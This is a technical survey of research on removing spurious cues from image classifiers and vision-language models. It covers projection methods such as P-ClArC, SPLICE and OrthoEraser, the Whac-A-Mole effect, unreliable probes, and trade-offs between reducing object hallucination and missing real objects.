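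Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing each kind of cue in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One cue was word overlap, because a sentence that repeats most of another's words often follows from it. They also created an irrelevant cue by adding double exclamation marks to some sentences, mostly those labelled "neither". To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace the cue in 20 examples, then labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for the exclamation marks. Twenty examples are too few to separate 0.7 from 0.8, but both are clearly different from 0.

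They then trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, on data in which cue and label were independent. To remove a cue, they repeatedly looked for a direction in the model's representation that revealed the cue and projected that direction out. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was largely gone and accuracy had dropped sharply. Removing punctuation the same way barely lowered accuracy.

The drop was largest for pairs of sentences that share most of their words although one doesn't follow from the other. Word overlap is misleading for these pairs, but Joshi and colleagues explain that a model still needs it, in combination with other features such as word order, to get them right. Something similar could happen with zebras if a model recognises them by a combination of stripes and a horse-like shape.

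### When the cue seems redundant

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removing a cue can increase the error even if the other features already contain everything the cue could reveal about the answer. They analyse linear regression without noise, in which the core features z determine both the target y and the spurious feature s. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The model uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do in this setting.

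Their smallest example has two core features and one training example:

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2, \qquad z = (1, 0),\; s = 1,\; y = 2$$

The training example contains no information about z₂. A model without s fits it with the weights (2, 0) and therefore predicts 2z₁. A model with s can fit it with smaller weights by predicting z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. This gives z₂ an effective weight of α, compared with 0 in the model without s. The correct weight is 2, so dropping s increases the error on new data whenever α is between 0 and 4.

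A second example shows why dropping s can affect groups differently. The target is now 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the spurious feature s is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the only training example is (1, 0, 0). The model with s has implied weights of 2 for z₂, which is correct, and −2 for z₃, which is off by 4. Without s, both weights are 0, so each is off by 2. Dropping s therefore harms a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps a group whose members differ mainly in z₃.

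Dropping the cue generally increases the error when the cue and the target are related in the same way in directions the training data don't cover as in directions they do, provided the cue's weight is not too large. The effect also depends on the other features. Khani and Liang prove that, outside a special case, statistics about the cue and the target alone cannot determine whether dropping the cue helps or hurts. For the same cue values and targets, they can construct test data on which it helps and test data on which it hurts. This remains true even if the cue and the target are independent, so balancing the dataset does not guarantee that removing the cue is safe.

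They found similar effects in small neural networks. In one experiment, a network had to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph wears lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wears earrings. The network had 1,000 labelled photographs and received the earrings label as an extra input. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column is for a remedy called robust self-training.

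| Group | Share of people | With earrings input | Without it | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Removing the cue raised accuracy in the worst group by almost 26 points but lowered it by 11 points among people who wear both. About two thirds of people belong to groups that lost accuracy. The differences were larger for a text classifier of toxic comments. When Khani and Liang removed identity words, accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments containing the word "gay" and rose by 19 points on harmless ones.

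In robust self-training, the model that uses the cue first labels a large set of unlabelled examples. A new model then learns from these labels and the original ones without seeing the cue. In the linear setting, with enough unlabelled examples, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, including its mistakes. In the lipstick experiment, self-training with 50,000 unlabelled photographs recovered most of the loss in overall accuracy, but only about a tenth of the loss among people who wear both.

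Khani and Liang also found, in a test with pairs of handwritten digits, that the gap between the two models narrowed with more training data. This suggests that the problem is worst for rare classes, because the data leave the most undetermined about them.

Their results are about models retrained without the cue. Switching off a pathway in a trained network is different because the other weights cannot adjust. In the smallest example, setting the weight of s to zero without refitting leaves the prediction z₁, so the model gets even its training example wrong, predicting 1 instead of 2.

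### Removing one of several cues

Real images often contain more than one misleading cue. To study this, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a set of composite images with a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object on the right. The task is to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of the cars have a background that matches their class, such as an alley for a city car or a forest road for a country car. Likewise, 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

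The researchers trained ResNet-50 classifiers and measured how much accuracy dropped when one or both cues were unusual for the car. They tried several methods designed to reduce reliance on misleading cues, including Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in their Waterbirds paper. Group DRO gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest losses, and needs cue labels to form the groups. The table lists the drop in percentage points, compared with accuracy on images where the cues appear in the same proportions as in training.

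| Training method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one cue, either the background or the object, made an unusual version of the other more than twice as harmful. Li and colleagues named this effect after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which another mole pops up after each hit. It appeared with all four methods they trained with labels for only one cue. All four still improved accuracy on images where both cues were unusual.

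The effects on ImageNet were smaller. When Li and colleagues retrained a classifier's last layer on images with altered textures, the advantage that a watermark gives to cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three images. They also tested a remedy that trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered cue, and another classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets for a given image. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but the user has to know all the misleading cues in advance. The researchers left a theoretical explanation of the effect to future work.

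### An additive rule for gains and losses

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simplified linear classifier for two classes. Each image has a core, which is evidence from the object itself, and several shortcuts, which are cues that usually agree with the class in training but may not do so later. All of them are independent of one another within each class. In the version based on logistic regression, the strength of a piece of evidence is

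$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where ρ is the share of training images in which it points to the right class. Covering a shortcut means editing the training images so that it appears at random, after which the classifier gives it no weight. If the core points to the right class, the classifier is correct exactly when the margin M is positive:

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{aligned}} s_j - \sum_{\text{opposed}} s_j$$

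The sums include only the shortcuts that are not covered. Aligned shortcuts point to the right class and opposed shortcuts to the wrong one.

Suppose the core has strength 1, shortcut A 1.2 and shortcut B 1.5. The table gives the margin for each combination.

| Image | Nothing covered | A covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts aligned | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| A aligned, B opposed | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
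| A opposed, B aligned | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Both opposed | −1.7 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

In images where A is aligned and B is opposed, A helps the core outweigh B. Covering A removes this help, so the margin falls from 0.7 to −0.5 and a correct answer becomes wrong. The worst-case margin, however, improves from −1.7 to −0.5. Alavi proves in general that covering another shortcut never makes the worst case worse, but that it turns a group from right to wrong whenever the shortcut was aligned and at least as strong as the group's positive margin. The remaining shortcuts can stay uncovered if the core is stronger than all of them combined.

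This matches what happened on UrbanCars, where a normal background had helped the classifier compensate for an unusual object. When the classifier relied less on backgrounds, it lost that help on images where only the object was unusual, but backgrounds also misled it less on images where both cues were unusual.

Improving the worst case may not help a rare class overall. The zebra calculation also becomes a sum when the odds are converted to logarithms. In the awkward pose, the worst-off animals are the 2% of zebras whose stripes don't show. Removing the stripe cue raises their margin from −4.6 to −0.7, because the classifier no longer counts the absence of stripes as evidence against a zebra. But it also lowers the margin of the other 98% from 2.3 to −0.7, so the classifier no longer recognises any zebras in that pose.

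Khani and Liang describe another way in which removing one cue can make another more harmful. In their example with two spurious features, dropping one and refitting the model raises the weight of the other from 2/3 to 1. In Alavi's logistic version, removing a cue can do harm without such an increase. The other weights stay the same after retraining, so removing the cue has the same effect as setting its weight to zero in the trained classifier. A network whose other weights are frozen can't learn to rely more on its remaining cues, but removing a cue can still weaken the evidence for correct answers.

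### Tests on deep networks

Alavi's proofs assume two classes, independent cues, a linear classifier and edits that leave the core intact. Real networks violate most of these assumptions, so Alavi also tested the predictions on several such networks. In every test, Alavi trained classifiers on edited images rather than switching off a pathway inside a trained network.

In the largest test, a ResNet-18 learned to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the class in 95% of the training images. Alavi trained networks for all 16 combinations of covered shortcuts and measured how accuracy changed in each group when one more shortcut was covered. Of the 512 changes, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of these were in the predicted direction. When the newly covered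 shortcut was aligned and an opposed one remained uncovered, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points.

In groups whose opposed shortcuts were all already covered, covering an aligned one lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average, and by 24.5 points when it was the last shortcut left, although the prediction was no change. Accuracy fell because the core feature, the animal, was unreliable. A network that used only the animal was right about 73% of the time. The shortcuts had helped the network correctly classify images in which the animal looked like the other species. A zebra in an awkward pose presents the same problem, because its remaining evidence points to the wrong class.

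Covering some shortcuts does not protect against others. In an experiment with eight shortcuts, covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points in groups where only the other four were opposed.

Alavi also made a version of Waterbirds with two misleading cues, the background and a photo agency's watermark. One test trained only a classification layer on top of CLIP's unchanged image encoder. This test is the closest to a vision-language model, although it doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent.

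| Covered cue | Neither opposed | Background opposed | Watermark opposed | Both opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 94.5 | 96.2 | 68.0 |
| Background | 99.7 | 99.4 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Watermark | 99.4 | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.5 |
| Both | 98.2 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 96.6 |

Covering the background lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on images with a misleading watermark, and covering the watermark lowered it by 10.3 points on images with a misleading background. Worst-group accuracy, here the last column, rose in both cases. Alavi found the same pattern when training the whole image encoder and in a ResNet-50.

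These tests support the rule's predictions about which groups gain and which lose, but not about the size of the changes. For the ResNet-50, the average strengths of the core and shortcuts would give every group a positive margin, so the rule would predict no errors. The errors come from individual images with weaker cores or stronger shortcuts than average, and an engineer would have to measure those strengths image by image.

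The CLIP test also helps distinguish between the two explanations of the Whac-A-Mole effect. Covering the background did not make the classifier more sensitive to the watermark. Its measured sensitivity went from 5.6 to 4.9, although the scale of this measure varies between training runs. Accuracy on images with a misleading watermark still fell, as we would expect if the classifier could no longer use a helpful background.

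## Why removing one cue also removes others

Suppressing a cue can also reduce accuracy on classes for which it is irrelevant, if it is entangled with a cue that helps identify them. The network may represent the two cues with similar activations. Or it may represent them separately, but because they often appear in the same photographs, an engineer who tries to measure one measures a mixture of both. The second problem is easier to correct because the fault is in the measurement, not the network.

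### Estimating a direction and projecting it out

To find the direction for hurdles, an engineer collects images with and without hurdles, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. The direction from the activations without hurdles to those with hurdles is called a concept activation vector. The engineer can compute it by training a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and using its weights, or by subtracting the average activations without hurdles from the average with them.

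The two methods can give very different results, because a classifier also gives weight to activations that only help it cancel out noise. Bareeva and colleagues compared both with the actual change in a ResNet-18's activations when a green box appears in a computer-generated picture of a bird. For pairs of pictures that differed only in the box, the difference of averages had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the true change, while the classifier's weights had 0.10. The similarity for the difference of averages fell to 0.56 with ordinary training images.

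Once the engineer has a direction, a method called P-ClArC (Projective Class Artifact Compensation) removes it while the network is running. It replaces the activations a with

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{T}(a - z^{-})$$

Here a is the list of activations for one image at the chosen layer, v is the cue's direction scaled to length 1, vᵀ is the same vector written as a row, and z⁻ is the average activation over images without the cue. The product vᵀ(a − z⁻) measures how much further the image lies along v than the average image without the cue. The formula subtracts that much of v, so every image ends up with the same value along v, whether or not it contains the cue. The later layers then process the corrected activations as usual.

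P-ClArC assumes that every other concept is orthogonal to v. If that were true, images without the cue would all have the same value along v, and the formula would leave them unchanged. In practice, these images vary along v, as Bareeva and colleagues found in both of their datasets.

A small calculation shows what this costs. Let v be the direction for hurdles and u the direction for a zebra's stripes, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. A zebra without a hurdle has activations z⁻ + s·u, where s is the strength of its stripes. The correction turns this into z⁻ + s(u − 0.6v), and the strength that remains along u is

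$$s\,(u - 0.6\,v)\cdot u = s\,(1 - 0.6^2) = 0.64\,s$$

The zebra image has lost 36% of its stripe signal even though it contains no hurdle. In general, the share lost is the square of the cosine between the two cues' directions. The remaining vector has a length of 0.8s, so a classifier refitted after the correction could recover part of the loss by measuring the signal along a different direction. Zero-shot CLIP can't do this because its text embeddings stay the same.

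Typical overlaps in vision-language models are smaller. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured them in CLIP, SigLIP and the DINO family of encoders, using image sets that systematically combine properties such as shape, size and colour. Directions for different properties had an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Uselis et al. also prove that, in an idealised setting, a classifier trained on some combinations of properties can work reliably on all of them only if the directions are at right angles. Current encoders come fairly close to this, but some overlap remains.

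If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, projecting out one removes only 1% of the other's strength. But these losses add up when an engineer removes many directions. Removing fifty directions at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of 0.1 to the zebra's stripes, would remove half of the stripe signal. Some pairs can also overlap far more than the average, and stripes on a hurdle and stripes on an animal are likely to be such a pair.

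### How a detector for one cue comes to use another

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that removal can go wrong even when the network keeps two concepts perfectly separate. They study probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The activations consist of separate features for the concept and for the main task.
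- The concept features alone are enough to detect the concept without error.
- In the examples closest to the probe's decision boundary, the task features also indicate whether the concept is present.

Under these conditions, a probe that maximises its margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples) always gives some weight to the task features, because they widen the margin even though accuracy is already perfect. Common training methods tend to maximise the margin when a perfect separation exists.

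Four invented examples are enough to show the effect. In each, the concept is present when the concept feature p is positive, and the sign of the task feature m gives the answer to the main task.

| Concept feature p | Task feature m | Task feature after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 |
| −3 | 1 | 2 |

The signs of p and m agree in only two of the four examples, so the task feature is no better than chance at detecting the concept. But those two examples are nearest the boundary. A probe that uses p alone has a margin of 1, whereas one that gives p and m equal weight has a margin of 1.41, so training favours equal weights. Projecting out this probe's direction replaces m with (m − p)/2, which makes the task feature depend on the concept that the engineer wanted to remove. The first two examples lose all their task information, and an example with p = 2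 and m = 1 would have a task value of −0.5, which reverses the answer.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the training and projection many times, as Joshi and colleagues did with word overlap. This method is called iterative nullspace projection. They prove that later rounds can't undo the damage done by the first and that, under mild conditions, each round shrinks the activations, which can eventually reach zero.

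Their experiments used language models and no images. The concept to remove was negation words when the task was detecting contradictions between sentences, the author's gender when it was detecting mentions of other users in tweets, and the author's race when it was classifying the sentiment of tweets. In a fourth task, an artificial one about finding number words, the concept was sentence length. Each experiment began with a classifier trained on examples that all had the same value of the concept. Such a classifier has no reason to use the concept, so a good removal method should leave its accuracy unchanged.

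On the artificial task, accuracy always fell to 50% (random guessing), and it fell faster when the concept and the answer were more strongly correlated. Accuracy on contradictions also fell to random guessing, except when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated. On the two tweet tasks, accuracy dropped below 60% whenever there was a correlation.

Stopping the removal early can leave a classifier that relies more on the unwanted concept than the original did. In one run on the artificial task, accuracy first dropped in the seventh round. By then, changing the sentence length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal started.

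Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a classifier that doesn't use the concept. This would be easy to do with images. An engineer could train a horse classifier on photographs without hurdles, apply the hurdle suppression and see whether accuracy changes.

### A timestamp, a white box and blond hair

P-ClArC can use a difference of averages instead of a probe's weights, but this also picks up whatever else tends to appear with the cue. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) show this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, and their estimated directions are similar. When the researchers added the necktie direction to an image generator's internal representation of a portrait, the new portrait had a necktie but also gained features such as a moustache and glasses.

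They then measured the effect on suppression in VGG16, an image classifier with no text component, which was trained to recognise blond hair. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the portraits with blond hair and on 0.5% of the others, so that the classifier would learn to use it. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and to 10% of those without, which made it harder to estimate a direction for the timestamp alone.

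The researchers tested three versions of the classifier on two sets of images. The clean set had no timestamps or boxes, while every image in the attacked set had a timestamp.

| Classifier | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Good | Poor |
| P-ClArC with the ordinary direction | Much worse than the original | Slightly better than the original |
| P-ClArC with an orthogonalised direction | Good | Good |

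Removing the ordinary direction therefore caused a large collateral loss and hardly fixed the original problem. Heatmaps of the image regions that contributed to this direction highlighted both the box and the timestamp. Heatmaps for the orthogonalised direction highlighted mainly the timestamp.

The ordinary direction probably did so badly because timestamps and boxes are correlated in the training images. Boxes are 40 percentage points more common among images with a timestamp than among images without one, so the difference of averages contains 0.4 of the box's effect. If the timestamp and the box have equally strong effects at right angles to each other, the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.37 with the box's direction, even though the network represents the two separately.

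Contamination by hair colour is probably worse. If 15% of all the portraits show blond hair, 93% of those with a timestamp do, compared with 10% of those without. The estimated direction would include more than 80% of the effect of blond hair, which the classifier needs. None of the clean images contains a box, so the box can't be the main cause of the loss on them.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends the simple precaution of estimating the direction from images of a single class. Using only blond portraits would keep hair colour out of the timestamp's direction, but not the box, which appears with the timestamp just as often within the class. For the horse detector, comparing horses with and without hurdles would keep the horse out of the estimate, but not the riders and sand that come with show jumping.

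In vision-language models, this problem can arise without any images, because engineers can build directions from sentences. Some methods remove gender from CLIP's embeddings by projecting out everything spanned by the embeddings of sentences such as "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor". *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) points out that this also removes "doctor". Suppose the two embeddings are d + g and d − g, where d stands for the doctor and g for gender. Their sum is 2d, so projecting out both embeddings removes the profession completely. The paper's own method projects out only the differences between such embeddings, in this case 2g, which contains only gender.

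*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) also warns that projection can remove useful information from these models. To compensate, it adds back a neutral value along the removed directions, averaged over examples whose gender or other attribute is hard to tell. This keeps the embeddings within their usual range, but every embedding receives the same value, so it can't restore the differences between images that the projection erased.

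### Forcing directions apart

Erogullari and colleagues obtained their better direction by estimating many concepts together and penalising overlap. They place the directions in the rows of a matrix C and minimise

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\|CC^{T} - I\|_F^2$$

The first term measures how badly the directions fit the labelled images. For directions of length 1, each entry of CCᵀ is the cosine between two concept directions, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second term is the sum of the squared cosines between different concepts. α sets how much this term counts, and the researchers can also give extra weight to selected pairs. In the timestamp experiment they used 42 concepts, including blond hair, the timestamp and the box, with α set to 1 and a weight of 100 for the selected pairs.

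The directions are the ordinary ones when α is zero, but a very large α puts them at right angles and may leave them no longer corresponding to anything in the images. To detect this, the researchers track AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept lies further along the concept's direction than a random image without it. In one experiment on CelebA, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 put the directions at right angles without lowering the average AUROC, while much larger values lowered it sharply.

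The average hides differences between concepts. When the researchers adjusted existing directions for VGG16, the score rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young", while "black hair" hardly changed. They suggest stopping when the largest drop for any concept exceeds a limit, which is safer than watching the average. But the limit only protects labelled concepts. If nobody has labelled stripes, nothing in the method keeps the hurdle direction away from them.

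*ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that separating the directions afterwards doesn't fix the underlying problem, because the original estimates still can't isolate a concept's own contribution from that of everything correlated with it. The timestamp experiment shows that separating them afterwards can be enough when somebody has listed the relevant concepts. However, the experiment had no class that depends on white boxes, and neither test set included images with a box but no timestamp. The results therefore don't show whether the classifier could still use the box where it was genuine evidence, as in the zebra example.

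### Protecting the features worth keeping

An engineer may not have a list of concepts to protect. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, look for them automatically in Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text. Their aim is to stop it from producing nudity without spoiling other pictures. They use a sparse autoencoder, as in the ablations of CLIP's sparse features, but add a step that protects other features:

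1. Find the features that are more active for prompts about nudity than for matched harmless prompts.
2. Subtract the contribution of these features from the activations, run the result through the autoencoder again and see which other features change most. These are the coupled features.
3. Add up the contributions of the nudity features to get a direction d_raw, and remove the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the coupled features.
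4. Subtract a multiple of what is left from the activations.

In symbols, with P as the projection onto the space of the coupled features,

$$d^{*} = (I - P)\,d_{\text{raw}}, \qquad \tilde{h} = h - \lambda\, d^{*}$$

Here h is the original activation vector, h̃ is the corrected one and λ is the strength of the intervention. Since d* is at right angles to the protected space, the correction can't change the component of h within that space.

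On a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, an automatic detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's output. Suppressing the nudity features directly reduced the count to 17, and OrthoEraser reduced it to 5. A score for how well images match ordinary captions fell from 31.34 to 30.87 with direct suppression, but only to 31.33 with OrthoEraser. Suppressing only the coupled features left 604 detections and lowered the caption score to 29.95, which confirms that these features mostly carry harmless content.

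The caption score covers only everyday scenes, and the protection can also miss features, because Shi and colleagues find the coupled features using only prompts about the unwanted concept. A feature that is inactive on those prompts will usually show no change, so it won't be protected. If an engineer searched for features coupled to hurdles using pictures of show jumping, the search would probably miss a feature specific to zebras.

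Protection also means that part of the unwanted cue may survive. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a projection called SPLICE that tries to avoid this. It is an oblique projection, which removes one direction while leaving a chosen other direction unchanged, even if the two are not at right angles. Mathematically, it requires

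$$P\,\Sigma_{x,z} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{x,y} = \Sigma_{x,y}$$

where P is now the SPLICE projection, Σ_{x,z} is the covariance between the activations and the unwanted concept, and Σ_{x,y} is their covariance with the task. The first condition ensures that no linear classifier can detect the concept, and the second preserves the task's linear relationship with the activations.

We can compare the three approaches using the earlier example. Suppose the "horse" score measures the activations along the hurdle direction v, and the "zebra" score along the stripe direction u. The cosine between v and u is again 0.6.

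| Intervention | Hurdle's effect on "horse" | Stripes' effect on "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Project out v | 0 | 0.64 |
| Project out only the part of v at right angles to u | 0.36 | 1 |
| Oblique projection | 0 | 1 |

Because the two cues overlap, ordinary projection also weakens the zebra cue, while protecting u leaves 36% of the hurdle's misleading effect in place. In this example, subtracting 1.56 times as much cancels the remainder. This may be one reason OrthoEraser needs a λ of 3. Shi and colleagues found that smaller values let some nudity through, while larger values began to change other parts of the pictures.

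The oblique projection distorts other activations, although it looks ideal in the table. A third pattern in the same plane, at right angles to v, would contribute 1.25 to the zebra score instead of the original 0.8. The distortion grows as the two directions get closer. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method can change the activations considerably and that it sometimes fails in the middle layers of a network.

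SPLICE was tested mainly on language models. In Llama 2 7B, it was meant to remove stereotypes about which professions are male while preserving factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". Factual gender multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7 before SPLICE and by 24.3 after it, compared with 12.1 and 5.9 after two projections that don't protect factual gender. In Llama 3 8B, the factor fell from 19.0 to 13.4 even with SPLICE, so the protection was incomplete. The only image test used the raw pixels of portraits, where SPLICE removed smiles while keeping the regions around the eyes that reveal glasses.

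Holstege and colleagues also prove that all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if someone refits the final linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The protection is therefore most useful for models that nobody will refit, such as zero-shot CLIP.

### When both cues are the same feature

All these remedies require the network to represent the unwanted cue and the useful one at least somewhat differently. A network may have a single feature for stripes that is active for both hurdles and zebras. The cosine between the two cues' directions is then 1, and projecting out the hurdle's stripes removes the zebra's stripes completely. If the engineer protects the zebra's stripes instead, nothing is left to subtract. An oblique projection is impossible because it would have to delete and preserve the same direction, and Holstege and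 colleagues' theorem excludes this case.

The orthogonality loss would still produce two directions at right angles, but they could not both represent stripes. The hurdle direction might instead represent wooden poles or sand. Suppressing it would not harm zebra recognition, but the classifier could still mistake striped hurdles for horses.

A network can also keep only a limited number of directions fully separate. The small CLIP model that Joseph and colleagues studied has a 768-dimensional space, which has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but they found 49,152 features in it using an autoencoder. Most of these features can overlap very little, but they can't all be at right angles.

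Before choosing a remedy, an engineer can check why the directions for two cues overlap. Matched pairs of images, like those Bareeva and colleagues used, remove most of the effect of cues that merely appear together. The engineer could paste striped hurdles into ordinary photographs, edit the stripes out of zebra photographs, and compute the cosine between the two average changes in the activations. A pasted object can hide something else, as the green box sometimes hid a bird's beak, so the engineer needs many pairs with the object in different places. If the cosine is much lower than the one estimated from ordinary photographs, a better estimate of the direction should prevent much of the loss. If it stays close to 1, the network uses the same feature for both kinds of stripes, and no choice of direction will separate them at that layer.

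## Suppressing cues in models that answer in text

CLIP always picks one of the sentences it receives, so a misleading cue can only make it choose the wrong class. A model that answers in text can also report an object that isn't in the picture, an error known as object hallucination. For example, a model that relies on bird feeders to detect birds may report a bird whenever the picture contains a feeder, and may overlook a bird when there is no feeder.

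*SpurLens* measures both errors. For each object, GPT-4 lists things that often accompany it, and an object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show each one. The researchers then ask the model whether the object is in the picture and keep the cue that changes its answers most. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers from LLaVA-v1.6, averaged over the kinds of object in COCO.

| Images | Cue visible | Cue not visible |
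|---|---|---|
| Object present | 95.6 | 79.6 |
| Object absent | 21.8 | 2.7 |

If suppression made the model treat every image as if the cue were missing, hallucinations on images with the cue would fall by 19 points, but recognition would fall by 16. The model would then make fewer mistakes only if the object was absent from more than about 46% of the images that show the cue. People mostly photograph feeders when there are birds on them, so suppressing the feeder cue might well not reduce mistakes on such pictures. The estimate is rough because images without the cue may also be harder for other reasons.

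Even an instruction in the prompt can reduce hallucinations while making a model worse at recognizing objects that are present. Giving Meta's Llama-3.2 a list of possibly misleading cues lowered its hallucination rate on images with such a cue from 11.0% to 4.8%. But it also lowered the model's recognition of objects shown with their usual cue from 95.1% to 73.3%.

### Fewer invented objects, more missing ones

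Interventions inside the model can have the same effect. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) ranked the 1,024 attention heads of LLaVA-1.5's language model by how much their attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words. They then ablated candidates one at a time and selected the 32 heads with the largest effect on the probability of those words.

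They trained small additional weights for these heads instead of switching them off, using pairs of captions to teach the model to prefer a human's caption to its own hallucinated one. They also lowered the score of object words whenever the 32 heads together placed less than 8% of their attention on the image. With their settings, this penalty cuts the odds of an object word by at most about 55%.

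On 400 COCO images, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37% to 23%. The captions also shrank from 61 words to 30 on average, and the share of real objects they mentioned (recall) fell from 78% to 70%, so the model left out about one in ten of the real objects it would have mentioned before. This is probably partly because the human captions used for training are short. When both versions had the same limit of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), the share of captions with a hallucinated object still fell from 28.0% to 21.5%, so the improvement doesn't come only from cutting captions off. But we can't tell from average recall whether the missing objects are a random sample or mostly rare ones.

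*Two Causes, Not One* (2025) calls the two errors fabrication and omission, and argues that they have different causes. If so, there is no reason to expect a method that reduces one to reduce the other, and studies need to report both.

### Grounding and hallucination components

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the parts of five models that produce hallucinations. They used POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", and chose its adversarial version, which asks about absent objects that often accompany the ones in the picture. Their method, activation patching, has three steps:

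1. Run the model on the ordinary image and store its activations.
2. Add noise to the vectors that represent the image, until the model's accuracy falls to chance.
3. Run the noisy version again with one component restored to its stored activations, and measure how far the answer recovers.

A component is the attention part or the MLP part of one layer. Its indirect effect is

$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

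where Δ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. Liu and colleagues computed this effect for 1,000 questions, scaled it by the total effect of the noise, and compared the questions that the model answered correctly with those on which it hallucinated. A component belongs to the grounding pathway if its effect is larger on correct answers, and to the hallucination pathway if its effect is larger on hallucinations. The difference must be statistically significant and exceed 0.3 standard deviations.

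These labels don't refer to any particular cue. Suppressing the hallucination pathway therefore changes the model's answers about every object, including objects that no cue caused it to hallucinate.

Liu and colleagues suppressed the pathway by multiplying the output of its components by a factor s, which was 0.25 for Qwen3-VL and 0.5 for the other models. The table gives percentages before and after suppression. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the other two if half of the questions are about objects that are present, as in the sample the researchers used to choose s.

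| Model | Components scaled | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 of 72 | 8.4 → 4.0 | 88.2 → 87.2 | 84.8 → 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 20 of 80 | 18.4 → 4.4 | 84.8 → 84.6 | 88.0 → 73.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6 of 56 | 15.6 → 5.6 | 88.4 → 86.4 | 92.4 → 78.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 16 of 96 | 15.5 → 9.0 | 88.0 → 87.8 | 91.5 → 84.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B, all | 30 of 64 | 5.0 → 1.5 | 88.5 → 79.5 | 82.0 → 60.5 |
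| LLaVA-v1.6-7B, strongest ten | 10 of 64 | 5.0 → 3.0 | 88.5 → 88.5 | 82.0 → 80.0 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in hallucinations of up to 76% with minimal loss of accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed, but only because two large changes cancelled out. Llama-3.2 hallucinated 14 percentage points less often but missed present objects 14 percentage points more often. They report that InternVL3-8B recognised 92% of present objects before any intervention, which agrees with the calculation.

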